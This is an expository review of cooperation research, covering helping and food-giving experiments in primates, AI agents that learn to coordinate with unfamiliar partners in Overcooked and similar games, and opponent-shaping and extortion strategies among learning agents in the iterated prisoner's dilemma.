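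A lack of concern for the partner could explain why the chimpanzees did not help when there was no reward for them, but not why they passed up grapes of their own. Nolte and Call suggest that the chimpanzees may have taken the task for a contest in which the faster animal would get everything, since in training each ape had worked both sides alone and eaten all the food. In an earlier experiment that Tomasello reviews, most chimpanzees did hand a partner the tool it needed for a joint task. The same species can succeed or fail at similar problems, depending on the set-up and the individuals.

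The cooperative task provides better evidence than the helping task about whether theory of mind is sufficient for cooperation. Chimpanzees are among the animals with the best evidence for theory of mind, yet here they failed to cooperate even though both partners would have benefited. Evidently, an animal with the ability may not apply it, or may not see that the situation calls for cooperation. But Nolte and Call did not measure what these chimpanzees understood about their partners. If the chimpanzees never noticed that the partner had no tool, the experiment shows only that an unused ability is not enough, rather than that understanding the partner's needs is not enough.

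The comparison between species is less secure, because six animals of each species from one zoo can't represent all bonobos and chimpanzees. Using a few different animals might have reversed the result. The only male bonobo took part in both of the mixed pairs that shared nothing. Most of the bonobo pairs were female, and wild female bonobos share food and support each other more than males do.

### Unprompted giving and shared infant care

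Comparing many species gives a better idea of which animals are willing to give. In *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children. They wanted to measure unrequested giving, whereas the bonobos were responding to a reaching hand.

Food sat on a sliding board outside the enclosure. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within reach of the others, but the handle was too far from the food for the puller to take any. The puller had to leave the place nearest the food and keep hold of the handle, because the board slid back if it let go. This resembles a single gift in the give-or-keep game, with effort in place of the payment of 1. The researchers counted how often groups delivered food in the last two of five test sessions, after the animals had had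 plenty of opportunity to learn that pulling brought them nothing. They counted only animals that pulled more when there was food on the board than when there was none.

The best predictor was how much animals other than the mother help to care for infants. Biologists call species with extensive care of this kind cooperative breeders. Among non-human primates, the main examples are marmosets and tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. A group of five lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6 per cent of trials in its last session. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that adult marmosets call the young and hold out food for them, and that captive groups may share up to 80 per cent of the food they obtain in tests.

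Burkart and colleagues also tested whether unprompted giving depends on cognitive abilities such as theory of mind, using brain size as a rough measure of those abilities. Species with larger brains gave slightly less, but this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for infant care. Weak links between giving and tolerance over food, and between giving and pair bonds, disappeared too. Whether a species hunts cooperatively made no detectable difference.

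These results show that a small-brained monkey can be very willing to give. They don't show that understanding others is irrelevant to giving, because brain size is only a crude measure of theory of mind. A marmoset could give at level 1, by responding to the presence of others near the food. It needs a motive more than a detailed model of the others' minds. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, whose work *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* discusses, similarly argues that helpers in cooperatively breeding species must have some motive to help, even if the motive evolved because they were helping relatives or because others punish those who don't help.

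Human children fitted the pattern that Burkart and colleagues found in the other primates. People other than the mother provide about half of human childcare after early infancy, whereas other ape mothers raise their young almost entirely by themselves. Burkart and colleagues suggest that our ancestors already had the cognitive skills of apes, that sharing childcare added a motive to give without being asked, and that the combination produced the shared intentionality Tomasello describes.

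The experiment falls well short of establishing this history. Eleven of the 15 species were represented by only one group, so a few individuals could have raised or lowered the result for a whole species. The researchers tested one group of chimpanzees and no bonobos, the apes that shared tools in Leipzig. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out that all the cooperative breeders except humans belonged to a single family of monkeys. These related species may be generous for some other reason that they share.

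Evidence from outside the primates is mixed. According to *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, azure-winged magpies have helped others in experiments but meerkats have not, though both species breed cooperatively. In one study, cotton-top tamarins also did not help, although the primate pattern depends largely on their family. Shared infant care may therefore make unprompted giving more likely without guaranteeing it.

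## Artificial agents that work with unfamiliar teammates

Unlike a marmoset that feeds its group, two artificial agents that share a single score need no motive to give, because whatever raises one agent's reward raises the other's. They can still waste each other's efforts if they fail to coordinate, like two people who step the same way in a corridor. Coordination is hardest with a partner the agent has never met, and researchers have studied this problem mostly in a cooking game.

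### Why practice with a copy fails

In self-play, an agent learns by playing many games with copies of itself. The method produced programs that beat expert humans at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success does not carry over to games with shared goals. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does at least as well when a real opponent makes mistakes. In the paper's competitive example, the agent picks a branch that guarantees it 3, and it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, the agent counts on its partner to complete a plan worth 8 to both, and gets only 1 when the partner does something else.

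Strangers can also miscoordinate when neither makes a mistake. In the version of the give-or-keep game where gifts take effect only if both players give in the same place, two copies that learn together might settle on the left and earn 2 each per round. Another pair might settle on the right and do equally well. But if a player from the first pair meets one from the second, they always give in different places and lose 1 each per round. If half of all pairs settle on each side, two strangers can expect only 1/2 each per round. Something similar happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents that had learned together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would have guessed.

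Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to measure the problem. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then dish it up and deliver it, which earns them a shared reward of 20. In one of the five kitchens, the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. In another, called Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup without the other's help.

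The researchers recorded people playing in pairs and trained two networks to imitate them, each on a different half of the recordings. One network then replaced the human partner in tests. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with this simulated partner, where they struggled to match the scores of an agent that only imitated people. An agent that had trained with the other imitation network did much better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

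Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that planned ahead instead of learning by trial and error. But planning around the partner's behaviour helped these agents only if their model of the partner was exact. With an approximate model, the two cooks could get stuck.

### Practising with many kinds of partner

Recording human games is slow and expensive. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied population of artificial partners. They first trained several agents separately in self-play, so that each could develop its own habits. They saved copies of each agent from different stages of training, which added less skilled partners to the population. They then froze the copies and trained one new agent to do as well as possible with the whole population. This agent, called Fictitious Co-Play, scored higher with unfamiliar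 agents and people than did self-play agents or agents that had practised with an imitation of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

Suppose half of such an agent's training partners in the two-place game always give on the left and half always give on the right. A fixed habit then earns 1/2 per round on average, or 5 over ten rounds. The agent could instead learn to pick a place at random in the first round and then go wherever its partner went last, which earns 18.5 on average over ten rounds. This is a level 1 rule, so an agent can adapt to unfamiliar partners without building up a picture of each one.

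However, partners whose exact movements differ may still play in the same way. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to describe different styles of play in words, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. A language model then turned each description into a short program and revised it until the program's play fitted the description. An agent trained with these programs had the highest average score with new partners in all four environments, though its lead over the best rival was small in two of them.

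Agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with their worst test partner in two of the environments, Overcooked and a task in which two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. In Overcooked, nearly all the partners in their training populations had concentrated on fetching onions, so the agents had rarely needed to fetch onions themselves and did not do so when a new partner left the job to them. The agent trained with PopGen partners divided its work fairly evenly among four subtasks and switched between them depending on what its partner did.

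Teiletche and colleagues then varied the number of distinct partners while keeping the amount of training the same. With one or two, every agent they trained failed completely with at least one test partner. With three, the score with the worst partner rose sharply. Adding a fourth raised the average score by 34 per cent, but beyond four the average levelled off, as did the measured diversity of the partners. This plateau may be specific to Overcooked, since the researchers divided the game into only four subtasks and tested with only four partners. They also used no human partners. Scores with the worst partner varied so much between training runs that some agents probably still failed with one of the partners.

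Training with varied partners does not prepare an agent for an unfamiliar environment. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and environments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. In a foraging task, two agents had to reach the same goal and stay there. Agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved to unfamiliar places. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions could handle the new places, but when the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and positions. Varying both also produced the best scores in Overcooked with 73 human participants, in two kitchens where the agent had never trained.

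Zhang and colleagues also trained this agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. Predicting this well requires anticipating the partner's next action, so the task encourages a level 3 model. Without the task, agents that had trained separately scored lower when they played together. The agent's network also came to contain information about the partner's skill, although nobody had trained it to estimate skill.

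### Partner models that nobody designed

Networks can also learn to keep track of a partner without any prediction task. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents that were rewarded only for delivering soups and, early in training, for some intermediate steps. Each agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. The memory held 128 numbers, none of them reserved in advance for information about the partner.

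The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The wait between actions on a job ranged from one to nine time steps, and a partner's speed at one job was independent of its speed at the other. The agent could not see these speeds directly, but it could decide at every step which job its partner should do. A good agent would therefore find out which job its partner was better at and assign the work accordingly.

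These agents were tested in five small kitchens with partners whose combinations of speeds were new to them. They delivered more soup than two comparison agents, one without memory and one with memory that had trained with only one partner. The agents trained with many partners also more reliably matched each partner to the job it did faster, so their behaviour depended on the partner's abilities.

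The researchers used linear probes to look for a partner model inside the network. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a fact, here the partner's speed at one job, from the numbers in a network's memory. For each partner, they fitted the probes to 16 games and tested them on another four. At the start of a game, before the agent had seen its partner do anything, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the game went on. They also plotted the memories from many games on a two-dimensional map, where games with similar partners tended to lie close together.

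The partner model depended on whether the agent could influence its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another set of agents with the same variety of partners but no control over which job the partner did. Probes recovered much less about the partner's speeds from these agents' memories, less even than from agents that had trained with a single partner but could direct it.

The value of the information explains this result. Suppose a partner can produce 3 units at one job and 1 at the other, but the agent does not know which. If the agent assigns the work, knowing the partner's strength raises the expected output from 2 to 3. If it does not assign the work, that knowledge adds nothing unless it changes what the agent does itself. Training on reward alone does little to make a network store information that would not change its actions. The agent's own speed mattered for a similar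 reason. When the researchers made the agent faster, it learned to play without taking the partner's abilities into account, and when they made it slower, it had trouble learning to play at all. They chose a speed in between, so the experiment shows that a partner model can emerge under favourable conditions, but not that it usually does.

Probes can show that an agent's memory contains information, but not that the agent uses it. A slow partner leaves the pot empty for longer, which could affect any network's memory. That may be why probes worked at all on agents that had trained with only one partner.

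Better evidence that the agent uses what it stores about its partner comes from an experiment in which a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients was replaced halfway through a game by one that was fast at serving. Soup production dropped and then recovered, the agent moved its new partner mostly to serving, and the agent's memory came to resemble its memories from games played entirely with that kind of partner. A more direct test would be to alter the stored speed and see whether the agent assigned its partner a different job.

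In a final experiment, "blind" agents could observe only their own position, orientation and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients, some competently and some almost at random. The blind agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. They could not assign jobs, but knowing that a partner was useless would still help them decide how much to do themselves. The test partners were all either very good or very bad, so a rough impression of a partner's skill would have been enough.

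In all these experiments, the agents needed at most a record of how well a partner worked, which is level 2. They did not need to represent what the partner saw, wanted or believed.

### Working out what type of partner it is

Some designers build partner inference into the agent. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that sorts partners into types. A network compresses recordings of many agents' play into short lists of numbers from which it can predict their next actions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar lists into types. The agent practises with artificial partners of each type and is told which type it is facing, so it learns a suitable response to each.

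With a new partner, the agent has to work out the partner's type itself. At each step, it predicts the partner's next action under each type, gives more weight to the types that predict well, and redistributes a small share of the weight equally among all types in case the partner changes. It plays its response to the type with the most weight.

Sharing out some of the weight among types at each step helps an agent detect a change of partner sooner. Suppose there are two types, and each action that fits one type doubles its weight relative to the other. Without sharing, if a partner of the first type acts 100 times before a partner of the second type replaces it, the new partner must also act 100 times before the weights are level. If the agent shares out 2 per cent of the weight at each step, about six actions are enough. When Li and colleagues switched partners halfway through a game, a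 version without sharing did not detect the change, and its score fell.

They compared TALENTS with an agent that trained on the same populations but did not infer its partner's type. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar artificial partners in a harder version of Overcooked.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 90 |
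| Forced Coordination | 28 | 70 |

The fuller account, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), reports that the plain agent won in Forced Coordination with all three training populations. Li and colleagues suspect that doing one's own job well matters more than adjusting to others in this kitchen, because the division of labour is rigid. The fuller account adds a second possible reason, which is that the agent had few successes to learn from. An incompetent partner makes it almost impossible to deliver any soup there, and the training method deliberately returned to the partners with which the agent did worst. If so, the inference may have worked well even though the agent had not learned to cook well. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

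The fuller account also suggests that training with suitable partners can sometimes replace inference. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a plain agent scored 640 and TALENTS 648 when both had trained with partners that preferred different jobs, much like the partners they were tested with. With 119 human participants, whose behaviour was harder to anticipate, TALENTS had higher team scores than the plain agent and another comparison agent, averaged over three kitchens that included Forced Coordination.

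Even an accurate model of a partner may leave out what matters for coordination. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, built an agent that infers what its partner is able to do. It simulates how partners with different combinations of abilities would have behaved in the last task, and keeps the combinations that fit what happened. Within five tasks in a simulated household, a robot learned almost exactly which of 20 abilities its partner had. The share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent with a capable partner, and to below 5 per cent with a more limited one.

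In Overcooked, the estimates also improved and the agent gave its partner fewer impossible jobs. But with two of the three kinds of partner, corrections remained almost as frequent. Many ways of dividing the cooking are about equally good, so the agent could know that its partner was able to chop a tomato without knowing whether it would. A correction here meant that the partner had a different plan, even if the agent's would have worked just as well.

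The inference was even harder with human players. In 225 games with 15 people, the method often found no hypothetical partner that behaved enough like the real one, because it used only one plan for each set of abilities. Its estimates were much more accurate when it compared people's behaviour with several plausible plans.

### When two agents predict each other

When two plans are equally good, agents that predict each other may still fail to coordinate, because each may switch to the other's plan at the same moment. In the two-place game, if one player has just given on the left and the other on the right, each must decide whether to stay or move to the other's place. Its choice depends on its order of theory of mind, which is how deeply it nests predictions about its partner.

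| Order of the player | What it assumes about its partner | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner's last choice is a fixed part of the situation | Moves |
| 1 | The partner is at order 0 and will move | Stays |
| 2 | The partner is at order 1 and will stay | Moves |

Two players at order 1 both stay, each waiting for the other to move. If each player is at order 0 or order 2, both move and swap places, even when one reasons much more deeply than the other. In all these cases the players are still apart, so they repeat the error forever. They meet only if their orders differ by one, because then one moves and the other stays.

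Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found this pattern in agents built on the language model Llama 3.3. In the first and simplest game, the reverse of the two-place game, both agents scored 5 points if they made different choices and nothing if they made the same one. Each agent saw only its partner's last choice. They played 15 rounds after an initial failure, so the maximum score was 75. In the second task, two agents had to pass each other in a narrow grid, and in the third they made soup.

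| Orders of the two agents | Points in the choice game | Steps to pass (limit 30) | Steps to make soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 95–99 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 7–8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7–8 | 49–51 |

Raising both agents from order 0 to order 1 therefore didn't improve their performance in the first two tasks and improved it only slightly in the third. A pair at orders 1 and 2 did no better than a pair at orders 0 and 1, so the higher orders were not an advantage in themselves.

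Mu and colleagues then designed an agent that estimates its partner's order. It keeps three imagined partners, at orders 0, 1 and 2, and counts how often each fails to predict the real partner's choices. One version always relies on the imagined partner with the fewest errors. It scored 70 or 75 points with every partner whose order was fixed, but two copies of it scored 0 together. This is probably because the copies keep revising their estimates at the same time. Both start by assuming that the other is at order 0, so both stay. Each then concludes that the other is at order 1, so both move.

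A second version chooses among the imagined partners at random, favouring those with better records. Two copies of it scored 68 points, because chance eventually led them to act differently. A level 1 rule that uses chance and no prediction would have done as well. Under this rule, both agents toss a coin after each failure to decide whether to stay or switch, and repeat their choices after a success. They have an even chance of succeeding in each round until they first succeed, so they can expect to lose about one round in 15 and score 70.

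Matching orders mattered less when there were three options and any choice by the partner left two that would fit. The researchers also made the language model's answers more random in this test, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. In Overcooked, the adaptive agent also worked with partners that were not language models. Across a range of partners, it took 48 or 49 steps to deliver a soup, depending on the version, compared with 49 for an agent trained with a varied population.

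### Teaching language models to anticipate a partner

Asking a language model to think about its partner is the easiest way to add partner modelling, but it may achieve little. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in three Overcooked kitchens with Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model. Telling the model to consider its partner's observations, goals and likely next actions raised its average score by only 1.7 points, from 94.7 to 96.4. Showing it the partner's actual intention and next action raised the score by 23 points. Information about the partner was therefore useful, but the model gained little from trying to infer it.

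Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that words are a poor medium for such inferences, because a written prediction tends to commit the agent to a single guess. Their method, ToM2Vec, uses the model's internal numerical states instead. During training, two copies of the model play together, and the partner writes out its reasoning before it acts. The method takes ten of the partner's internal states from points spread across this text and trains the other copy to produce ten similar states from its own view of the game. The training never rewards that copy for winning. In later games, the trained agent has no access to the partner's reasoning. It first generates ten such states, then uses them to reason and act.

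The researchers tested the method in five settings, including a negotiation in which six parties with private preferences had to reach a deal. Another was Decrypto, a word game in which a player decodes a teammate's clues while an opponent tries to intercept them. Two agents work together to trap an adversary in Collab Capture and to get away from one in Collab Escape.

| Task | Untrained model | Told to consider its partner | ToM2Vec |
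|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 96.4 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 68% | 71% |
| Decrypto, wins as decoder | 10.4% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, wins as interceptor | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.5% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Collab Capture, success rate | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Collab Escape, success rate | 75% | 75% | 92% |

In Overcooked, ToM2Vec helped the model about half as much as seeing its partner's intentions did. A model trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning scored only 97.6, which supports the idea that the format matters. The results for Collab Capture and Collab Escape are less certain because they come from only six and twelve games, respectively. In Decrypto, the interceptor used the same training against the other players, so better anticipation is as useful to an opponent as to a teammate.

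The researchers paused Overcooked games at various points to test what the agent had learned, asking it questions with six possible answers. It correctly named the partner's next action 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the untrained model. It was right less often about what the partner thought the agent was trying to do (a level 5 question), but improved from 42 to 52 per cent. The correct answers to questions about goals and beliefs were whatever the partner said when asked, so the scores on those questions show only that the agent got better at predicting its partner's answers.

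The training carried over to partners from other model families. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the trained agent averaged 17.3 points more than the untrained model did with the same partner. But the partner's ability made a larger difference. The untrained model scored between 135 and 193 with GPT-5.4, depending on the kitchen, while the trained agent scored between 98 and 113 with another copy of Qwen3-8B.

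## Learning agents that shape how their partners learn

When two cooks share a score, a cook that predicts its partner's next move can use the prediction to help them both. In a single round of the give-or-keep game, the same prediction doesn't change the best move, because keeping earns 1 more whatever the partner does. Independent learners therefore tend to learn to keep. An agent might avoid this outcome by predicting how its actions will affect what its partner learns, and acting so that the partner learns to give. Researchers call this opponent shaping or co-player shaping. It is the strongest argument in reinforcement learning for modelling a partner in a social dilemma.

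### Including the partner's next learning step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method usually called LOLA. The give-or-keep game shows how it works. Suppose player A gives with chance *r* after a gift from player B and never gives after a refusal, while B gives in a share *y* of rounds. Over a long game A gives in a share *ry* of rounds, so the average payoffs per round are

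A: 3*y* − *ry* = (3 − *r*)*y*

B: 3*ry* − *y* = (3*r* − 1)*y*.

A naive learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed and adjusts its own to raise its payoff. If A is naive, it lowers *r*, because each unit of *r* reduces its payoff by *y*. Once *r* falls below 1/3, B loses by giving and learns to stop, so both end with nothing.

A LOLA agent assumes instead that B is about to take a learning step. B's payoff rises by 3*r* − 1 for each unit of *y*, so a naive B with step size *η* will change *y* by *η*(3*r* − 1). A can make this step larger by raising *r*, and A gains 3 − *r* for each unit increase in *y*. The total effect of raising *r* on A's payoff is therefore −*y* + 3*η*(3 − *r*). If *r* is 0.6 and *y* is 0.5, this is positive whenever *η* is above about 0.07. A then returns more gifts because doing so teaches B to give, even though it lowers A's payoff at first.

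In general, let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that determine how the two agents behave, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected payoffs. The first agent changes its parameters by

*δ* ∇₁*V*₁ + *δη* (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂,

where *δ* is its own step size and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. The first term is the naive learner's update. The second combines how much the agent gains when its partner's behaviour changes (3 − *r* in the example) with how strongly it can influence the direction of its partner's learning (3 in the example).

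The agent needs its partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule to calculate the second term exactly. This requires a demanding level 3 model, because the agent must forecast how its partner's whole strategy will change. Knowing the partner's payoffs also comes close to knowing what it wants (level 4).

Foerster and colleagues tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Adding 2 to every payoff turns their game into the give-or-keep game with a gift worth 2 instead of 3, so two agents that always give earn 1 each per round. The table shows the average payoffs on that scale. The second-order agent in the last row assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

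| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA agent and naive learner | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LOLA agent and second-order agent | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Most pairs of LOLA agents, which account for how their behaviour affects their partner's learning, learned to play tit-for-tat. In a pair of naive learners, which ignore this effect, either agent would gain by switching to LOLA, and its partner would then gain by switching too. A second-order agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, had a more accurate model of a LOLA partner than a LOLA agent has, but it earned less with that partner than another LOLA agent would have.

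How well an agent modelled its partner mattered more in the Coin Game, a harder task. Two agents, one red and one blue, collect coins of both colours. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate those parameters from the partner's moves.

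### When both agents expect a naive partner

When LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape its partner without adapting to being shaped itself. A second-order agent avoids this error only if its partner is first-order. This regress resembles the one in orders of theory of mind, where two agents at the same order can repeat an error forever.

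Repeatedly raising the order solves this problem if the updates eventually stop changing, but Willi and colleagues show that in some simple games they never do. Their method trains two update rules together until each is correct given the other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents using these rules earned nearly the highest possible total, though they did not learn tit-for-tat as LOLA agents do. The method also worked with a wider range of step sizes than LOLA.

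However, consistent assumptions did not remove LOLA's main theoretical flaw, which is that it can move agents away from outcomes that ordinary learning would preserve. Letcher had earlier suggested that the inconsistency might cause this flaw. Cooperation in this game therefore does not require an accurate model of how the partner learns, and such a model does not solve every problem with shaping.

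### Extortion

An agent that can shape its partner may shape it towards an unfair outcome. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduced strategies that let one player claim a fixed multiple of the other's gains. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) derives their form when a gift has cost *c* and benefit *b*. To earn *χ* times as much as its partner, a player can give with probability (*b* + *χc*) / (*c* + *χb*) after a gift and never after a refusal. In the give-or-keep game, a player can earn three times its partner's payoff by returning 60 per cent of gifts.

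| Share of rounds in which the partner gives | Partner's payoff per round | Extorter's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| All | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Over a long game, the extorter gives 60 per cent as often as the partner does, and the partner can't change this ratio. The more the partner gives, the more it earns, so a partner that simply adjusts its behaviour to increase its payoff will end up giving every time. The extorter operates at level 1, because it needs to know only the partner's last move. It can follow the rule without understanding why the partner gives in.

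Press and Dyson argue that only a partner with a theory of mind, meaning one that believes the extorter has its own strategy and can change it, has a reason to resist extortion. Such a partner might refuse to give, losing 0.8 per round to deny the extorter 2.4, in the hope of better terms. The refusal achieves nothing if the extorter has left its rule running unattended. Here a richer model of the partner can lead to less cooperation, at least while the two are in dispute.

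*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people gave in to extortionate computer programs. These programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and the human players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

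If both players extort, for example by each returning only 60 per cent of the other's gifts, giving dies out and both earn nothing. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion therefore does not last in a single large population, where successful extorters increasingly meet one another, but can last between two populations that evolve at different speeds. In their simulations of hosts and symbionts, slowly evolving hosts came to extort fast-adapting symbionts and took more than 90 per cent of the gains on average.

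### From extortion to cooperation

Differences in learning speed between agents also matter. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that see a long series of games with the same partner and update their networks only after the whole series. Their naive partners update after each batch of games. For the slower agent, the partner's learning is part of the environment, so the agent can learn to influence it by trial and error, without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

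Meulemans and colleagues first analysed the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact payoffs, and found that cooperation developed through three steps.

Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. Even agents that started out keeping everything learned to do this, because returning some gifts teaches a naive partner to give.

The researchers then let two of these extorters learn against each other, and both became cooperative. The give-or-keep game suggests why. If a player gives with chance *p* after a gift and *q* after a refusal, each extra gift from its partner brings the partner 3(*p* − *q*) and takes 1 from it, so the partner gains by giving more if *p* − *q* is above 1/3. For the extorter above, *p* − *q* is 0.6. Two such extorters earn nothing together, but each could earn more by giving more often, so both learn to do so.

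Finally, the researchers trained groups in which every agent played with every other. Groups with both naive and learning-aware agents came to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. When all the agents are learning-aware, none updates during a series of games, so none can discover that its behaviour affects what others learn. Agents can discover this by playing with naive partners, who also make it profitable to stop defecting every time. In mixed groups, the other learning-aware agents resist extortion, which pushes each agent towards fairer terms.

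The same account explains why LOLA leads to cooperation even though each agent wrongly assumes that its partner is a naive learner. The agent imagines a naive learner that starts with its partner's actual behaviour. After a few imagined learning steps, this learner still resembles the real partner, which is also trying to extort. The resemblance fades over more steps, so an agent that looks far ahead learns only to extort. Looking further ahead therefore made cooperation less likely. Two agents that did so fared badly together, and a new naive learner trained against one of them accepted unfair terms.

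The results also held for recurrent networks that learned from sampled games. These agents had to infer from play which kind of partner they faced. Cooperation depended on how they assigned credit. A naive learner updates from many games at once, so one act in one game can slightly change how it plays all the later games. When Meulemans and colleagues used an earlier method that overweights the reward from the current game, the whole group ended up defecting.

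The agents also played a two-player version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, though those partners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. Learning-aware agents that had trained in mixed groups divided the cleaning more fairly when they played each other.

### Cooperation without a built-in model of learning

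Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether cooperation needs this division into naive and learning-aware agents. They suspected that one agent could play both parts. A network with memory can adapt to its partner within a game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the parameters much more slowly, from one batch of games to the next. An agent's fast learning within a game could therefore let others shape it, while its slow learning through training could teach it to shape others.

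The agents played 100-round games with the same payoffs as in the study by Meulemans and colleagues, which are those of the give-or-keep game with a gift worth 2. Each learning agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities, one for giving in the first round and one for giving after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents saw the full history of the current game but were not told which kind of partner they had.

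The researchers used two training algorithms:

- Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent expected. The agents trained this way were independent learners.
- Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the agent's next observation, action and reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the action with the better forecast. The network had first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies.

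With both algorithms, the agents settled into cooperation across ten training runs with different random starting conditions. Neither algorithm had a built-in model of how a partner learns.

The agents did not simply learn from the fixed strategies that giving is worthwhile. When a gift is worth 2, giving more is worthwhile only if the partner's probability of giving is at least 0.5 higher after a gift than after a refusal. If the fixed strategies had responded only to the agent's last move, giving more would have been worthwhile against just one in eight of them.

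Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and cooperation collapsed into mutual defection both times. In one version, they removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only with another learner. In the other, they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent at the start of a game whom it faced. The agent received the actual probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a marker if its partner was a learner.

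The second result is surprising because agents that knew more about their partners cooperated less. Weis and colleagues explain that the label removed the need to work out a partner's strategy from its play. An agent with the label can treat games with other learners as a separate problem, for which always keeping is a stable solution. Without the label, it has to respond to what its partner does, so the partner has a reason to give.

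The researchers tested this explanation by reproducing the process one step at a time. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt to each one within a game. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two such extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation, both within games and over the course of training.

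The last step was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs of extorters later fell back into defection. The separate experiments show that each step can happen, but they don't prove that all the steps happened in this order in the mixed group. Early in the mixed training, though, agents began a game by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more as the game went on, which fits the explanation.

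### What the agents needed to know about a partner

These experiments show that self-interested learners can cooperate without a designer building in a model of how their partners learn. In this training set-up, though, the agents did need to infer their partner's strategy from the history of play, and the label was not a substitute. Agents with shared goals had already developed partner models that nobody designed, which helped them assign work. Here, inferring the partner's strategy also made an agent responsive enough for others to shape.

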